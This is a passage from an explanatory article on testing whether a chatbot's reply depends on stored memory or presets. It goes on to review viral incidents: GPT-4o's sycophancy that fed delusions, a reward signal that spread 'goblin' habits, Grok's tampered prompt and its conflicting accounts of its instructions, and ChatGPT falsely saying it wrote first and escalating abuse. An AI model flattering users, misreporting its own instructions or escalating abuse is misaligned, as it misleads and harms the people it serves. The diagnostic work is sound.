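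Twenty runs on each account are enough to detect a large difference. If Dana's true rate is 40% and the clean account never gives the advice, the test will reach significance about 95% of the time. If her true rate is 20%, that falls to 37%, and the investigator would need 40 runs on each account to raise it to 84%. A nonsignificant result from 20 runs is therefore poor evidence that two accounts behave alike.

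The result of 8 against 0 is good evidence that the two accounts differed during the test. It doesn't show that memory is the cause, because memory is only one of the differences between them. Dana's account may also be in a different experiment, or have a different age category or record with the safety checks. If each account kept returning to its own server, a fault in one server could also produce the split. The test assumes independent runs, so the investigator should spread them over several sessions. Testing a second and third clean account would make it less likely that the result came from something unusual about the first, but it wouldn't show which of the differences in Dana's account was responsible.

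### Removing one thing, then adding it elsewhere

To separate the possible causes, the investigator changes one thing at a time. Removing something from Dana's account tests whether the advice depends on it there. Adding the same thing to a clean account tests whether it is enough to produce the advice without the rest of her state. Suppose the tests, all in temporary chats, give these results:

| Account and condition | Advice in 20 runs |
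|---|---|
| Dana's, personalized | 8 |
| Dana's, personalized, custom instructions cleared | 7 |
| Dana's, unpersonalized | 0 |
| Two clean accounts, personalized, before any addition | 0 on each |
| First clean account, after storing "User has a job offer from Company A" | 6 |
| Second clean account, after storing "User's sister has a job offer from Company A" | 0 |

Clearing the custom instructions made little difference, although 20 runs could easily miss a moderate effect. The unpersonalized chats kept Dana's plan, cohort and age category and produced no advice, so none of these is likely to be the whole explanation. The cohort could still matter if its experiment changes how the memory system works. The first clean account then produced the advice with only the job offer added, which is much stronger evidence that the offer is the cause than the comparison with Dana's account was.

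The memory about the sister is a control, included because storing any memory at all might change the replies. Gupta used a stricter version of this control, shuffling each person's past ratings among the same items. The shuffled ratings still showed how generous the person was, but not which items they had liked. On a set of coat ratings, shuffling raised the average error by 0.144 points on a five-point scale for one model and 0.205 for another, so the models had been using the link between items and ratings. On film ratings, the increases were 0.020 and 0.029, too small to distinguish from chance. Comparing memory with no memory would not have revealed this difference. In Dana's case, the memory about the sister keeps nearly all the words and changes only whose offer it is.

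Making several comparisons also increases the risk that at least one difference will look significant by chance. Six occurrences against none has a p-value of 0.02, which would be convincing if it were the only test. Gupta planned ten main comparisons and divided the usual 5% threshold by ten. The investigator, with five comparisons, should use 1%. By that standard the job offer result isn't conclusive, and it would be sensible to run that condition and its baseline again, perhaps 40 times each, and report both rounds.

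Comparing one reply with the memory and one without it would be quicker, but two replies can differ for reasons unrelated to memory. *ConMem* (2026), a method for finding memories that mislead a model, uses such pairs and accounts for this. One judge compares the quality of the replies without knowing which is which, and a separate check decides whether the memory was used and changed the answer. If not, the method records no effect, however different the replies are. An investigator who sees the job offer mentioned in a bad reply should likewise ask whether the advice depends on it.

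### When a removal changes nothing

An entry can matter even if removing it has no visible effect. Dana's job offer might be in both a saved memory and the memory summary. If either copy is enough to produce the advice, the chatbot will still give it when only one is deleted. After testing each separately, the investigator may wrongly conclude that neither contributed.

*MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the simplest case, in which either of two memories lowers the quality of an answer by $\Delta$ and both together lower it by the same $\Delta$. Removing only one then changes the quality by exactly zero. The paper instead uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit or blame. The method adds the memories to the prompt in a random order, records how much each one changes the result when added, and averages over many orders. Each of the two memories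 lowers the quality by $\Delta$ in the half of the orders where it comes before the other, and by zero in the rest, so its average share of the blame is $\Delta/2$.

In one example, a model must work out which month a man was in Italy. The right answer is December 2023, but the researchers planted two differently worded memories that both gave January. The model scored 1.0 with neither memory and 0.5 with either or both. Across 745 test cases with planted faults, removing one memory at a time identified 68.3% of the faulty memories when a single one caused the error, but only 12.3% when two redundant ones did. Averaging over 16 random orders identified 83.2% in both situations.

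The faults were artificial, so these percentages don't indicate how often redundancy occurs in real accounts. But the example is plausible for a chatbot that stores the same fact in several places. An investigator without special software can get much of the benefit by removing all the entries related to the job offer together. If the advice stops, restoring each entry by itself will show which ones are enough to restart it.

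Yang and colleagues also removed memories from a fixed retrieved set, which a user of a consumer chatbot can't do. If the service always selects five memories for a message, deleting one lets a sixth take its place, so the test measures the effect of swapping the two. *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that when a system always retrieves a fixed number of memories, the contribution of each one can't be determined from the results of its answers. A memory can also get credit for the effect of others that are often retrieved with it. The problem is smaller on an account with only a few memories, where the service may retrieve every relevant one, so a nearly empty clean account is better for studying a single memory than an account with hundreds.

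### Crossing memory with a personality preset

Sometimes two kinds of state produce a behaviour only in combination. Dana used the default preset, so take another invented user, Omar, who got the same resignation advice on an account with a job offer in memory and a blunt personality preset. An investigator could test all four combinations on a spare account with 40 runs of each:

| | Default preset | Blunt preset |
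|---|---|---|
| No job offer in memory | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Job offer in memory | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |

Adding the memory alone raises the rate by 5 percentage points, and adding the preset alone raises it by 2.5. With both, the chatbot gives the advice 45% of the time, compared with the 10% expected if the two effects were additive. The extra 35 points are the interaction, which neither setting produces alone.

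Testing one setting at a time would have led to opposite conclusions depending on the starting account. On a clean account, adding either the memory or the preset looks almost harmless. On Omar's account, removing the memory cuts the rate from 45% to 5%, and removing the preset cuts it to 7.5%, so each looks like nearly the whole cause. Naming either one alone as the cause would be incomplete.

Estimating an interaction takes many runs because the estimate combines the chance variation of all four cells. In Omar's case, the rough 95% interval for the 35-point interaction runs from 16 to 54 points. With the same percentages but only 10 runs per cell, the interval would include zero. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) uses 10 runs per combination, but it can average across ten invented users, up to eight prompts and three model settings,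 for 2,000 runs in total. An investigator of a single incident has only one prompt and has to run it more times to compensate.

The investigator should run the four combinations in mixed order rather than finish one before starting the next. The "no memory" runs need an account with no job offer stored, so the simplest solution is to use two spare accounts, one with the memory and one without, and change the preset between short batches. Before adding the memory to one account, the investigator should check that both show similar rates.

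### Halving a list of 64 memories

Testing every entry separately is slow on an account with a long memory. With 64 entries and 10 runs for each, it would take 640 runs. If only one entry is responsible, the investigator can find it in 120 runs by repeatedly halving the list. The investigator splits the 64 entries into two groups of 32, tests each group with 10 runs, keeps the group that produces the advice and splits it again. After six rounds of 20 runs each, one entry remains.

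Programmers have long used this approach to find faulty changes in software. *Yesterday, My Program Worked. Today, It Does Not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes an automated version called delta debugging. In one case, a new release of a programming tool had stopped working with another program, and 178,000 lines had changed since the previous release. The method found the one change responsible within a few hours. *DDOR* (2026) applies the same idea to chatbots that refuse harmless requests, removing parts of a prompt until it isolates the words that trigger the refusal. An investigator could also use delta debugging on Dana's 12 earlier messages.

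Loading and deleting dozens of memories for each round would be awkward, since deletions may not take effect for days or weeks. The investigator can instead paste each group of entries as text above the question in an unpersonalized temporary chat. This tests how the model reacts to the entries but skips the step in which the service selects them. The investigator should first confirm that pasting all 64 entries produces the advice and that the question alone doesn't. If both are true, they can proceed with the halving, then store the entry it identifies as a real memory on a clean account and test it there.

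Chance is a bigger problem for chatbots than for most software, because a group that contains the responsible entry may still produce 10 ordinary replies. This could happen in any of the six rounds.

| Rate of the advice when the responsible entry is present | Chance that 10 runs all miss it | Chance of at least one such miss in six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6% | 4% |
| 20% | 11% | 49% |
| 10% | 35% | 92% |

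Ten runs per group are thus enough for an effect as strong as the one on Dana's account, but an effect half as strong needs 22 to bring the chance of any miss below 5%. Testing both groups in every round helps to catch a miss, because the investigator knows to repeat the round if neither group produces the advice. If the advice sometimes appears without the entry, the investigator should follow the group that produces it clearly more often, not the first group to produce it.

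*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts the method to a lift-control system and a small robot whose simulated failures didn't recur every time. The basic version runs each shortened scenario 30 times by default and uses Fisher's exact test to compare its failure rate with the original's. A second statistical test checks that the failures are of the same kind. A faster version runs each scenario once and repeats it only if the failure doesn't appear. This suits behaviour that almost never occurs without its cause, because seeing it once is then much stronger evidence than not seeing it once. The shortened scenarios often failed more reliably than the originals. The same might happen with memories, because a shorter list has fewer irrelevant entries that could interfere.

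Halving alone fails when the advice requires a combination of entries, such as "User has a job offer" and "User hates long goodbyes". Some round must put these into different groups, and then neither group produces the advice. Zeller calls this interference and solves it by searching each group while keeping all of the other in place. In an example with eight changes, where the third and sixth cause a failure only together, this takes seven tests. With 64 memories, the investigator would leave one group of 32 untouched, halve the other until one necessary entry remains, and then swap the roles.

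Both groups may also produce the advice, because each contains an entry that is enough by itself. Continuing the search in either group will find one of these entries, and repeating the search without that entry will find the other. A different entry might suppress the behaviour. If the list includes "User supports three children on one salary", a group without it may give the advice more often than the full list did. There could also be no single cause, as when forty mildly gloomy remarks about work each contribute a little. The rate then falls gradually as the list shrinks, and the investigator should report that instead of naming the last remaining entry as the cause.

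The effect of a surviving entry also depends on everything that stayed in place. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, worked with a web page that crashed a browser when printed. Cutting one line of the page down to what was needed for the crash took 26 tests. Shrinking the version that crashed while enlarging the version that didn't, until they differed as little as possible, took seven tests and ended with a single character. That character made the difference between crashing and not, but the rest of its tag was necessary too. They call a result 1-minimal if removing any one remaining item stops the failure, and they note that removing two or more at once might still leave a smaller set that fails. If halving on Omar's account ends with the job offer, this shows only that the offer matters on an account with a blunt preset.

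### Carry-over and the order of tests

Temporary chats keep earlier runs out of the chatbot's memory. Wang and colleagues also deleted the stored conversations on their test accounts between experiments. Deleting conversations is reasonable on a test account, but on Dana's account it would destroy evidence.

Sending the question from both accounts at once reduces the risk that an update explains the different answers, but that risk remains when the investigator tests one account before and after a change. They should therefore reverse the change where possible, for example by clearing the custom instructions, testing, restoring them and testing again. If the advice disappears and comes back, a coincidental update is a much less likely explanation.

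Refusals and broken replies need a scoring rule as well as a retry rule. Gupta published the plan before testing, kept all 2,800 model outputs, and used a fixed rule to score the 150 that didn't follow the required format. An investigator who drops awkward replies after seeing them could unintentionally turn an unclear result into a clear one.

Some steps can't be undone, so they should come last.

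| Order | Step | Can the investigator undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the question on Dana's account in personalized temporary chats | Nothing to undo |
| 2 | Repeat it there in unpersonalized temporary chats | Nothing to undo |
| 3 | Change the preset, then clear the custom instructions | Yes, from a copy, although the provider may reword a preset meanwhile |
| 4 | Add a suspected memory to a clean account | Not reliably; the account is no longer clean |
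| 5 | Repeat the question on Dana's account in ordinary chats | Not fully; the chats may enter her memory |
| 6 | Turn off memory on Dana's account | Perhaps not; the switch can start a deletion |
| 7 | Delete memories, chats or files on Dana's account | No |
| 8 | Change her plan or verify her age | Perhaps not; she may leave an experiment or an age category for good |

Many investigations can stop after the fourth step. The fifth is useful if the advice never appears in temporary chats, because those may differ from the ordinary chat in which Dana got her reply. The last three steps rarely justify the loss. An investigator who does delete something should remove one suspected item at a time and do a new set of runs before the next deletion.

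### Four outcomes and how to report them

Either account may reproduce the behaviour or fail to, which gives four outcomes. The suggested wording leaves room for the actual counts and dates.

| Dana's account | Clean accounts | What this supports | Wording for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces | Reproduce | The chatbot can do this without Dana's stored state, although that state may change how often | "Testers got the behaviour on the reporting account and on clean accounts. It does not require the reporter's personal state." |
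| Reproduces | Do not | Something specific to her account contributes, such as memory, settings or a cohort | "Testers got the behaviour in 8 of 20 runs on the reporting account and 0 of 20 on a clean account. The accounts differ; the cause is still unknown." |
| Does not | Reproduce | The report is plausible; her account may have changed, her state may suppress the behaviour, or chance may have hidden it | "Testers got the behaviour on a clean account but not on the reporting account. The chatbot can produce it." |
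| Does not | Do not | The behaviour is rare, has stopped, needs missing context or never happened | "Testers did not get the behaviour in 20 runs on each account. This does not establish whether the original exchange took place." |

The investigator should compare rates as well as filling in a row. If Dana's account gives the advice in 12 of 20 runs and the clean account gives it in 2 of 20, the first row applies, but her account also makes the advice much more likely. In the second row, a stronger verdict would be justified if removing the stored job offer from Dana's account stops the behaviour and adding it to a clean account produces it: "Adding the stored job offer to a clean account was enough to produce the behaviour."

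People most often misread the last row, because "could not reproduce" sounds like a polite way to say "fabricated". Suppose that, before any test, an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that Dana invented the exchange. If she did, the tests will almost certainly fail. If she didn't, they might still fail 60% of the time because the reply was rare or the company has changed something. After a failure, the probability of fabrication is

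$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 0.29$$

The suspicion of fabrication rises from 20% to 29%, which is not enough to justify an accusation. Establishing fabrication requires separate evidence, such as an altered export or a model name that never existed. A successful reproduction is also inconclusive, since it shows that the chatbot can produce the reply but not that it did so for Dana.

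However many runs the investigator does, only the provider's logs can show which memories the service selected at 21:42 on November 10, what complete text the model received, which experiments the account was in, and which model version and server produced the answer. The logs could also confirm that the exchange took place if Dana has no shared link or export. Outside tests can make one explanation more likely, but they only examine the service as it is after the incident.

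A provider could also rerun the logged request with parts of it left out. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) describes a method that randomly varies which stored memories reach the model, so that differences between the replies show what each memory does. It warns that doing this in a live product could make some users' answers worse. Running the same experiment on a saved copy of Dana's request, with her permission, would not affect anyone's answers.

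## Viral incidents checked against account state

Dana is invented, as is the clear result that one stored job offer explains her reply. Real incidents are seldom tested with 20 runs on each of two accounts. Outsiders usually have a screenshot, some guesses from other users and sometimes a short statement from the company. In several well-known cases, account state mattered less than people first thought, or in a different way.

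### The chat that ChatGPT seemed to start

On a Sunday in mid-September 2024, a Reddit user called SentuBill opened the ChatGPT app and found a conversation that began with a question from ChatGPT: "How was your first week at high school?" When SentuBill asked whether ChatGPT had written first, it said that it had, because it wanted to check in, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to ChatGPT ‘Coming Alive’ Fears* (2024). TechRadar's *OpenAI says ChatGPT messaging first was a bug, not a new feature* reports that ChatGPT later described this as a new ability to follow up on earlier discussions.

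SentuBill posted a link to the conversation. Some people remained sceptical, and one X user showed how somebody could have faked such a chat. Others believed it because they had seen something similar. One had asked ChatGPT about health symptoms and, a week later, apparently received an unprompted question about how the symptoms were progressing.

Many who believed the reports thought OpenAI was adding a feature. Laptop Mag at first suggested an A/B test, since the greeting seemed to require both memory and the ability for ChatGPT to start a chat. SentuBill had also signed up for a beta program. The guess was sensible, and it would have meant that whether a user saw the greeting depended on their test group.

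OpenAI then told Futurism and Laptop Mag that it had fixed a bug. It said that when a message had not sent properly and appeared blank, the chatbot "either gave a generic response or drew on ChatGPT's memory". Chat-history memory did not exist yet, so this presumably meant the list of saved memories.

If OpenAI is right, the model received the service's instructions, the user's saved memories and an empty message. With no question to answer, it had little to respond to except the memories. If one of them mentioned starting high school, asking about the first week would be an ordinary reply. On an account with no memories, the same fault might have produced "How can I help you today?", which users would have been less likely to post.

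This incident was almost impossible for a stranger to reproduce by the usual method because it depended on the original message being blank. Typing anything, even the exact words in SentuBill's screenshot, removed that condition. SentuBill couldn't have repeated it deliberately either without knowing that the message was blank. Failed attempts to reproduce the incident by typing a message, however many, would therefore not have been evidence against the report.

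ChatGPT's false explanation is also easy to understand. When SentuBill asked whether ChatGPT had written first, the conversation available to the model probably began with its own greeting. "Yes" was a fair reading of that text, which didn't include the failed message.

OpenAI's explanation fits the reports, including the one about health symptoms, but the company didn't say how many users were affected or publish any logs. It also described two kinds of reply without specifying which one SentuBill got. The reply mentioned high school, so it probably drew on memory, but a screenshot of SentuBill's memory page with an entry about school would have been much better evidence. One X user's video showed ChatGPT speaking first as soon as voice mode started. This could be the same fault, but OpenAI didn't mention voice in its statement.

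### Goblins and the "Nerdy" preset

After GPT-5.1 launched in late 2025, some ChatGPT users complained that the chatbot had become oddly familiar. OpenAI investigated its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The company was not especially alarmed at the time, since one "little goblin" in an answer could be charming.

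The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time OpenAI compared users with different settings. The "Nerdy" personality preset accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". All other replies together made up 97.5% of the total and contained the remaining 33.3% of mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of replies gives the relative rates:

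$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} = \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

A Nerdy reply therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins, on average, as a reply without the preset. OpenAI didn't publish the absolute rates, but an invented total of 300 mentions in a million replies shows what the ratio means:

| | Replies | "Goblin" mentions | Mentions per 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy preset | 25,000 | 200 | 80 |
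| No Nerdy preset | 975,000 | 100 | About 1 |

At these rates, 20 runs on a Nerdy account would have a 15% chance of producing a goblin, assuming no reply contains more than one. An investigator would need about 370 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one, and about 29,000 on an account without the preset. An ordinary reproduction test can therefore miss a difference this large between two groups of accounts, while a company that can search all its replies finds it easily.

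The ratio doesn't show that the preset caused the whole difference. People who choose a style called "Nerdy" may talk more about fantasy games, for example, which would make ChatGPT more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI had better evidence from training. During reinforcement learning, software scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to produce more replies like the high-scoring ones. One of these scores was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared replies to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", so differences in what users chose to talk about couldn't explain the result. In 76.2% of the datasets, the replies containing either word tended to get a higher Nerdy score.

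Reading the preset's instructions would not have revealed this. The part OpenAI has published specifies an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and playful language, but doesn't mention any creatures. With different training, the model could have mentioned goblins far less often under the same instructions.

The preset also can't explain the third of mentions that came from replies without it. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that, as they became more common with the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The company describes a loop that could spread the habit:

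1. Training rewards a playful style in the Nerdy condition.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a goblin.
3. The model produces goblins more often.
4. OpenAI reuses some of the model's replies as examples in a later stage of training.
5. The model learns the habit from those examples, which need not come with the Nerdy instructions.

OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the training data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as part of the same pattern, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

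Testers comparing two accounts on the same day could measure the preset's effect correctly and still miss a proportional rise of this kind. If training triples the rate both with and without the preset, the ratio stays at 78 to 1, but ordinary users see three times as many goblins.

Later events support OpenAI's account. OpenAI retired the preset in mid-March, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. By the figures above, removing the preset should have eliminated about two-thirds of all goblin mentions. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy preset, but its rate of goblin mentions was higher than GPT-5.4's because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. By then, a goblin reported from an account with default settings was ordinary model behaviour.

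All the evidence about the cause comes from OpenAI, though several kinds of it agree. Outsiders can test one small part, because OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to Codex, its programming tool, and published a command that starts Codex without it. Anyone can run the same tasks both ways and count the creatures mentioned. This would test the instruction's effect on GPT-5.5, but not the effect of the old preset.

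### The agreeable GPT-4o and the new memory

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had expected the change to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it, so users who noticed a difference had no release date to compare with their chats.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this fault because people often like answers that agree with them. The update had also added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in such tests as an extra training signal, so the test partly measured whether the training had succeeded.

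OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and didn't mention memory. The longer report of May 2 mentions memory in two places, which are easy to confuse. One is a list of changes in the update, which included better use of memory, user feedback and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have combined to make the version of the model that everybody received more sycophantic.

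In the other passage, OpenAI says it had seen that, in some cases, "user memory contributes to exacerbating the effects of sycophancy", but it had no evidence that memory "broadly increases it". OpenAI doesn't say how many cases it examined or how it separated the effect of memory from the effect of the update.

Some people think memory played a much larger part. OpenAI announced chat-history memory on April 10, two weeks before the update. Futurism interviewed people who traced their own or a relative's delusions to that change. One man's former wife came to believe she had found spiritual entities inside ChatGPT. When he mentioned the date of the memory upgrade to another husband in a similar situation, the other man said it "aligns perfectly".

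The dates alone can't settle this, because the two changes came so close together:

| Dates in 2025 | Chat-history memory | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 10 | Not launched | Earlier version |
| April 10 to 23 | Launched | Earlier version |
| April 24 and 25 | Launched | OpenAI gradually releases the update |
| April 26 and 27 | Launched | Updated version; OpenAI changes the system prompt late on the 27th |
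| April 28 and 29 | Launched | OpenAI returns users to the earlier version over about 24 hours |
| After April 29 | Launched | Earlier version |

Someone who remembers that a partner changed "in April" could be describing the effect of the model update, chat-history memory, both, or neither. The table has no period when the updated model ran without chat-history memory, so only people who had turned memory off or hadn't yet received it could show what the update did on its own.

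Dated chats would be more informative than recollections. If ChatGPT began to encourage a delusion on April 15 and its replies used details from other conversations, the update couldn't have started the problem, and memory would be a plausible cause. If the change came on April 26 and faded after the rollback, the update would be the more likely cause. Even a clear change on April 15 might not be due to memory, because these users often had long, intense conversations that could have developed the same way without it.

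The phone call between the two husbands is weak evidence because one man supplied the date before the other agreed with it. Chad Nicholls, a machine learning researcher who described an obsession of about six months, also suspected that long-term memory was the cause. An update that lasted a few days can't by itself account for six months of sycophantic replies, but that doesn't establish memory as the cause, because GPT-4o also tended to reply this way outside those days. In the ChatGPT tests by Kirgis and colleagues described earlier, it reinforced delusions in temporary chats on new accounts, where it had no memory to use.

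The family of Austin Gordon, who died by suicide, argues in a lawsuit that GPT-4o's expanded memory helped create a deeper intimacy with him. Futurism reports that in his last conversation ChatGPT referred to things he had told it in the past. These references show that stored information reached ChatGPT's replies, but not what it would have written without that information.

The evidence that the update made ChatGPT more sycophantic is much stronger than the evidence about memory. OpenAI traced the fault to the model's training and withdrew the update. The evidence about memory consists of one cautious sentence from OpenAI and later experiments by Jain and colleagues, in which memory profiles made some models more agreeable but not others. They did not test GPT-4o.

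### Why ChatGPT started swearing

In August 2026, ChatGPT began swearing in chats with people who hadn't asked it to. Graham Barlow, a technology journalist, was chatting with it about the animated series *Jujutsu Kaisen* when it used the f-word to describe how awful a character's actions were. Barlow had written "God damn" but nothing stronger. His colleagues had noticed the same thing, and he quickly found two Reddit threads about it.

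In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, Barlow concluded that ChatGPT had matched the informal tone of the conversation. That week, OpenAI had updated its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The document treats not swearing as a guideline that "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history" can override without an explicit request. For example, ChatGPT may swear if someone asks it to talk like a realistic pirate. Barlow also pointed out that OpenAI had been making its models more conversational.

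The February 12, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* already contains both the pirate and the phrase about user history. That wording had been in the document for 18 months, so it can't explain why people noticed a change in swearing in August 2026. OpenAI's release notes for the August 18, 2026 update list changes concerning relationships with teenage users, questions based on false premises and honesty about what the model can do, among other things. The notes don't mention swearing, though they do refer to "a few other small changes".

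The "more conversational" note doesn't help much either. It dates from January 22, 2026 and describes a new personality prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant, a model that OpenAI had replaced by August.

The Model Spec describes what OpenAI wants from its models, and the company trains them towards it, but publishing a new version doesn't by itself change a model that is already running. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that models in use didn't yet fully follow it. The guideline can explain why OpenAI might tolerate swearing in a casual chat, but not what made ChatGPT swear more often than it had in July.

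A model change is a better candidate. On August 6, Plus and Pro users got an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default for Free and Go users the same week. The accompanying safety document, *GPT-5.6* (2026), says the new models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. In the announcement, OpenAI promised a more consistent tone but didn't mention swearing.

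Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift* repeats a Business Insider report that the swearing roughly coincided with the switch to Luna. If that timing is right, the swearing probably started before the Model Spec changed. But the report found no agreement about the cause, and OpenAI declined to comment.

The model change doesn't obviously explain why some users saw more swearing than others. Alexis Boger, who uses ChatGPT for recipes, got a suggestion for "big ass kolaches" and thought the chatbot was copying the way she wrote. *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом*, an article by Вильтовский on the Russian site Lifehacker, quotes a Reddit user who said that ChatGPT answered in the same style they used with it. Another Reddit user quoted there rejected the idea because they had never sworn at it.

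If the user remembers correctly, that last comment counts against the claim that only people who swear got sworn at. It doesn't rule out mirroring for everyone else. The new models might swear occasionally at anybody and much more often at people who swear themselves. The model version would then interact with the user's own swearing, as Omar's preset did with his stored job offer.

People also used "mirroring" to mean two things. ChatGPT could pick up a user's style from the current conversation, which any tester can copy and replay, or from memory and notes about how the user likes to be answered. Barlow's "God damn" was in the current conversation, so that incident can be explained without stored state. Explaining Boger's recipe might require stored state, but only if the coarse language was in her earlier chats and not in the request.

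Researchers at Lancaster University had already found that the current conversation can be enough to elicit abuse from ChatGPT. They exposed it to sustained hostility, and it mirrored and sometimes escalated the abuse, even producing explicit threats, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Escalates to Abusive Language in Hostile Conversations, Study Finds* (2026). Desmarais's *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* (2026) reports that it insulted people and swore in tense human conflicts. The study appeared in April, so ChatGPT could already behave this way months before the wave of complaints. However, the hostile exchanges in the study were very different from a friendly discussion of a television series.

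Evidence from November suggests that newer models in general swear more. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) covers a report by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. Connor Frank, who wrote the report, told The Economist that "Models swear when stuck, and mostly to themselves." The report makes an increase between model generations more plausible, but in one of Business Insider's examples, the model swore while describing an amount of sliced green onions, when it was neither stuck nor talking to itself.

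| Explanation | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The Model Spec update | It came out in the week Barlow noticed the swearing | The relevant wording was 18 months old, and the release notes list no change to it |
| The new default models | They arrived at roughly the right time | OpenAI hasn't confirmed it, and the timing is approximate |
| Mirroring within the chat | The Lancaster study and several users' impressions | It doesn't explain the increase in August |
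| Mirroring from stored history | The amount of swearing varied between users | At least one affected user reported never swearing |

Barlow acknowledges that it isn't clear whether OpenAI intended the change. The explanation rests on one conversation, a few reports from other people and a reading of the document, and it wasn't tested. In a fairly simple test, people who swear at ChatGPT and people who don't could all have asked for the same noodle recipe, with and without personalization, and counted the replies containing an expletive. Comparing the old and new models would have been harder once OpenAI replaced the old one in the app.

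### Grok and "white genocide"

For a few hours on May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics and got a reply about white genocide. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, had publicly accused South African leaders of pushing for such a genocide, so users had an obvious reason to suspect that someone had deliberately instructed Grok to raise the subject.

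This incident was easier for outsiders to assess than any of the ChatGPT cases because Grok was answering publicly on X. While the replies were still online, people could read them directly instead of trusting a screenshot from one account. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that users got replies on that topic even when their questions had nothing to do with South Africa. A change shared by all accounts, unlike a memory on one account, can explain why the same unusual topic appeared on many unrelated accounts on the same day.

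xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt of Grok's reply bot on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said that the change had bypassed its usual review. xAI gave the time as "PST", although California was on daylight time in May, which leaves an hour's doubt for anyone matching replies to the change.

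Grok gave users incompatible accounts of whether it had been instructed to discuss white genocide. It told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to do so, according to SpaceDaily, but when CNBC asked, it denied being programmed to discuss the topic, eWeek reports. The first answer is closer to xAI's later statement, although the company said the instruction was unauthorized. A user who received only one answer had no way to tell whether it was the more accurate one.

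xAI's explanation fits what people saw, and it names a place and a time for the change. The company also published Grok's system prompts on GitHub afterwards, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). This lets outsiders read the published version, but they still depend on xAI for what the prompt contained on the morning of May 14, who changed it and whether the change was really unauthorized. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. It had not made clear whether Grok's comments questioning the Holocaust death toll, from about the same time, had the same cause.

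Two months later, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in replies on X. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed a directive from the system prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, thought that changes to Grok had encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. The removal suggests that xAI thought so too, but it doesn't show what the directive did. xAI could have tested that by running the same messages with and without the directive.

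### Other confirmed changes

A company can also withdraw a faulty model before many people have heard of the problem. On June 6, 2025, OpenAI said in its release notes that it was rolling back a version of o4-mini released less than a week earlier. The update was meant to improve the length of replies, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI didn't say what was flagged, so a user who got an unusual reply from o4-mini that week can't tell whether the reply was part of the problem.

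The accidental cut in the GPT-5.2 case affected only users who had chosen the Extended thinking setting. OpenAI confirmed the mistake and its dates but published no measurement of its effect on answers. Anthropic gave much more detail about the faults behind its 2025 routing problem and the 2026 decline in Claude Code, neither of which required personal memory.

Memory incidents are harder to confirm because each one depends on private information. Brian Del Rosario's complaint that a chatbot kept mentioning his divorce is more convincing than a single odd reply, because the subject came up in several unrelated conversations. Hindustan Times reports that the chatbot also kept bringing up his wish to lose weight. Futurism reports a milder case, in which ChatGPT kept recommending British-style pubs to a British immigrant in the United States.

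These reports make memory a likely cause, but none includes a comparison with memory removed. In the pub case, the user could easily run one by asking for somewhere to eat in temporary chats with and without personalization and counting the pubs. That would give him better evidence about memory than exists for most viral incidents.

### Ranking the evidence

The ranking below is for the cause of each incident as a whole, including causes that have nothing to do with the account.

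| Rank | Incident | Best evidence for the cause | Part played by the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goblins | OpenAI's counts across users, comparisons on identical tasks, and the fall after it retired the preset | The preset had a large effect, but users without it were affected too |
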